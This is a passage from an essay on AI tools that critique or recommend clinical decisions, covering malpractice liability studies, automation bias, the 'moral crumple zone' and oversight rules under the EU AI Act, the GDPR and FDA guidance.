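A follow-up study comes closer to comparing the two modes. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint of a study that *Nature Health* published in March 2026, had 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a bleed despite a correct AI warning. Among jurors told that he read the scan only after seeing the warning, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided against him, compared with 74 of 140 (52.9%) among those told that he read it once before the warning and again afterwards.

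Deciding first may therefore protect someone who later disagrees with an AI. But this radiologist also looked at the scan twice, and jurors may have credited the extra effort. Testing a version in which he read the scan twice after the warning would show whether deciding first or the second reading mattered. The medical news site AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a second reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the abnormality.

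English courts decide medical negligence cases without a jury, so mock jurors' judgments are an imperfect guide to how a court would judge the doctor. But the German doctors also judged a colleague more harshly for rejecting an AI's advice to follow standard practice.

### When the objection is on file

A critique can leave a more awkward record than a flag on a scan. Suppose the file contains the objection "Your reasons leave out other road users", followed by the doctor's click on "keep decision". If a crash follows, it will look as though the critic foresaw it. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on a similar problem with X-rays. He says that once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to convince them that a trained radiologist should be excused for missing it.

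Suppose the critic has raised the same objection to 500 decisions to stay silent, and five of those patients later crashed. An investigator who opens one of those five files sees a warning that came true, but not the 495 warnings that didn't. Knowing the total would help the investigator, as knowing error rates helped Bernstein's participants. But it would not show that the other 495 objections were mistaken. Unlike a flag on a healthy scan, which is a false alarm, an objection can be right even if the patient never crashes, because the doctor may still have been wrong to ignore the risk to other road users.

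Overriding a critique should not by itself make the doctor negligent. English courts generally ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have acted as she did, and whether their view stands up to logical analysis. A written reply that sets out a safe plan, such as the lift to work from a colleague, would probably help her more than no critique on file. Overriding the critique without replying could easily hurt her, because the record would show that she knew about the danger but give no sign that she thought about it.

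Fear that an AI's advice will stay on record may push people to follow it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) asked radiologists whether 90 patients needed a follow-up scan after a chest X-ray. The radiologists judged the same X-rays once alone and three times with a sham AI that was wrong about 12 of them. For eight patients without cancer whom the AI wrongly flagged, they recommended an unnecessary scan 51.4% of the time when working alone, 80.5% when they thought the AI's result would not be saved, and 86.0% when they thought it would be.

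The difference between the last two figures was statistically significant, but the analysis covers only five radiologists, and the difference amounts to about two decisions out of 40. The effect on missed cancers went in the same direction but could be due to chance. A radiologist at real risk of a lawsuit might feel more pressure than these volunteers did. Grayson Baird, who worked on both this experiment and the 2026 study, warns in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that disagreeing with AI has become too risky, and that patients undergo unnecessary tests as a result.

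In the epilepsy case, the patient could lose his licence and perhaps his job. If the critic objects to silence but never to reporting, a doctor may report patients just to keep objections off her record. Deleting the log would remove that pressure, but it would also deprive an injured cyclist of evidence and prevent the hospital from noticing a bad critic. It would be fairer to log the objection, the doctor's reply and the number of times the critic has raised the same point, and to have the critic look for objections to reporting as well.

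### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisations behind it. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and whose pilots received much of the public blame. The autopilot had disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, leaving the pilots in a confusing situation with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude.

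Ben Green makes a related criticism of public policy in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and concluded that people often can't do the oversight the policies require. The policies then make faulty algorithms look acceptable and shift responsibility from agencies and vendors to front-line staff. Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and to submit both to public review before adopting the algorithm.

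A doctor who has only seconds to approve an AI's recommendation is clearly in a moral crumple zone, where she can be blamed for a decision she had little control over. If the AI critiques her decision instead, she has more control, so blaming her is fairer. If she had time to think, received a clear and correct warning about the risk to other road users, and dismissed it without a reason, she deserves much of the blame for what followed.

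Other failures would look like her fault when they weren't. Suppose she plans to report the patient, but the critic misquotes the GMC's guidance and persuades her not to. The log will show that she had the right answer and abandoned it, which looks worse than following a bad recommendation. Or suppose the critic raises no objection because the hospital set its threshold for objecting too high. The log will show that she made the decision herself and nobody questioned it. Critique mode can therefore make misplaced blame more convincing, because she did make the first decision.

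An investigator should ask who could have prevented the error. The developer could have tested whether the critic quotes guidance correctly, and the hospital could have lowered the threshold or given doctors more time. Green's demand for evidence also applies to critique. After the AI Consult trial, a hospital can't assume that doctors will tell good objections from bad ones.

### Decisions that people owe one another

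In *Bearing the Moral Weight*, the philosopher Susienka argues that something can be missing even when a decision is right. Judges, doctors and citizens have duties to particular people, and in her view they owe it to those people to make certain decisions themselves. Someone facing life in prison, or losing cover for a life-saving treatment, deserves a decision from a person who appreciates what it means for their life and conveys that to them. She calls this bearing the moral weight.

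If nobody bears responsibility for a decision, the person it concerns does not receive the respect they are due, and the people who handed the decision to a machine weaken their own ability to take responsibility. Susienka concludes that people should have a right to a human decision in at least some high-stakes cases, and that public debate should settle which ones.

Her argument is against AI that decides, so it doesn't rule out AI that critiques or AI that recommends. A doctor bears the weight of the decision if she reads the recommendation "report him", thinks about what losing his licence will do to this man, and rings him before she contacts the DVLA. She doesn't bear it if she edits her note until the AI returns no more objections, even though she wrote the first version herself. Critique mode does have the advantage that the doctor starts from her own view of the patient.

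The cyclist might care more about whether the decision was correct than about who made it. Susienka gives good reasons to value human attention, but they don't show that it outweighs a large difference in accuracy. Her argument is stronger when nobody can demonstrate such a difference, as when someone must choose between a patient's trust and a stranger's safety.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article mentions this risk in particular for systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. This wording applies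 most directly to assistants that recommend decisions, but critiques are also a form of information.

Awareness of over-reliance may not help much, since many students in Lyell and colleagues' study followed wrong alerts despite a warning. Article 14 also mentions only over-reliance, but Penda's clinical officers erred more often by ignoring good alerts. Nor does the article require anyone to decide before seeing the AI's answer.

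The Act may exempt AI systems that critique decisions, but it would rarely exempt those that recommend them. It lists uses that normally make a system high-risk, such as marking students' work and choosing job applicants. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four exemptions in Article 6(3). One covers a system that improves the result of "a previously completed human activity". Another covers a system that detects departures from earlier decision-making patterns, provided it is not meant to replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review. The other two cover narrow procedural tasks and preparatory work.

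The Act's preamble gives the example of software that checks a teacher's marks afterwards and flags any that don't fit the teacher's usual pattern. Software that proposed the marks would normally count as high-risk. The exemption therefore suits a critic that points out inconsistency, such as two similar essays that a teacher marked differently.

The exemption suits an influential critic much less well. *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high risk AI systems*, an analysis by the Italian law firm ADVANT Nctm, explains that an exempt system must not materially influence the outcome. A critic that reverses one decision in five would have trouble meeting that condition, so the exemption is easiest to get for critics that change very little.

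Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider can't escape the high-risk category just by requiring a human to take part, and a system that profiles people can't use the exemptions at all. If several components together materially influence a decision about someone, they count as one system, so a designer couldn't hide a recommender behind a separate module that only words objections.

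These guidelines are a non-binding draft, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final interpretation. According to the European Commission, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

The doctor's assistant may not be high-risk to begin with. The Act does not govern her clinic in England, and reporting an unfit driver does not clearly match any listed use. In an EU country, the assistant could still count as high-risk if it were part of a medical device that needs outside certification. The Article 6(3) exemptions don't apply to those systems.

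Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects the patient rather than the user. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law, with safeguards such as the right to contest the result. Critique and recommendation both normally fall outside Article 22 because a person decides. But European data protection authorities advise that a token approval does not count as human involvement.

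In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a recommendation that doctors almost always followed might count as an automated decision. A critique is less likely to, because the doctor makes her own decision, but the court has not considered an AI critic whose objections users always follow.

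Britain replaced its version of Article 22 of the GDPR through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The test under the new rules is whether a decision had "meaningful human involvement". The rules allow more automated decisions than before but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

### American rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Under its non-binding guidance of 29 January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), software for professionals is exempt from regulation if it meets four criteria. It must work from ordinary medical information, must not analyse medical images or signals, must support a professional's decision without directing it, and must let the professional check the basis for its recommendations.

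A list of treatment options can meet these criteria, but a single specific answer normally can't. However, the FDA no longer intends to enforce the rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, provided the software meets the other criteria. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

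Software that objects to a doctor's own order can avoid regulation somewhat more easily than software that gives a single answer in advance. The FDA's examples of software exempt from regulation include warnings about drug interactions and alerts that a doctor has ordered the same test twice. A duplicate-test alert may even advise cancelling the second order, which is as direct as many recommendations. Software for urgent decisions stays regulated whether it critiques or recommends, because a doctor in a hurry is unlikely to have time to check its reasoning.

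The FDA's criteria for medical devices concern the prevention, diagnosis and treatment of disease, so an assistant that only helped an American doctor decide whether to report a driver would probably not qualify. A feature that estimated the patient's seizure risk could qualify, especially if it predicted seizures within the next few hours. The FDA considers software that predicts heart problems within 24 hours a device and will continue to oversee it. The agency might therefore check the assistant's seizure predictions and leave the hospital to check the moral advice.
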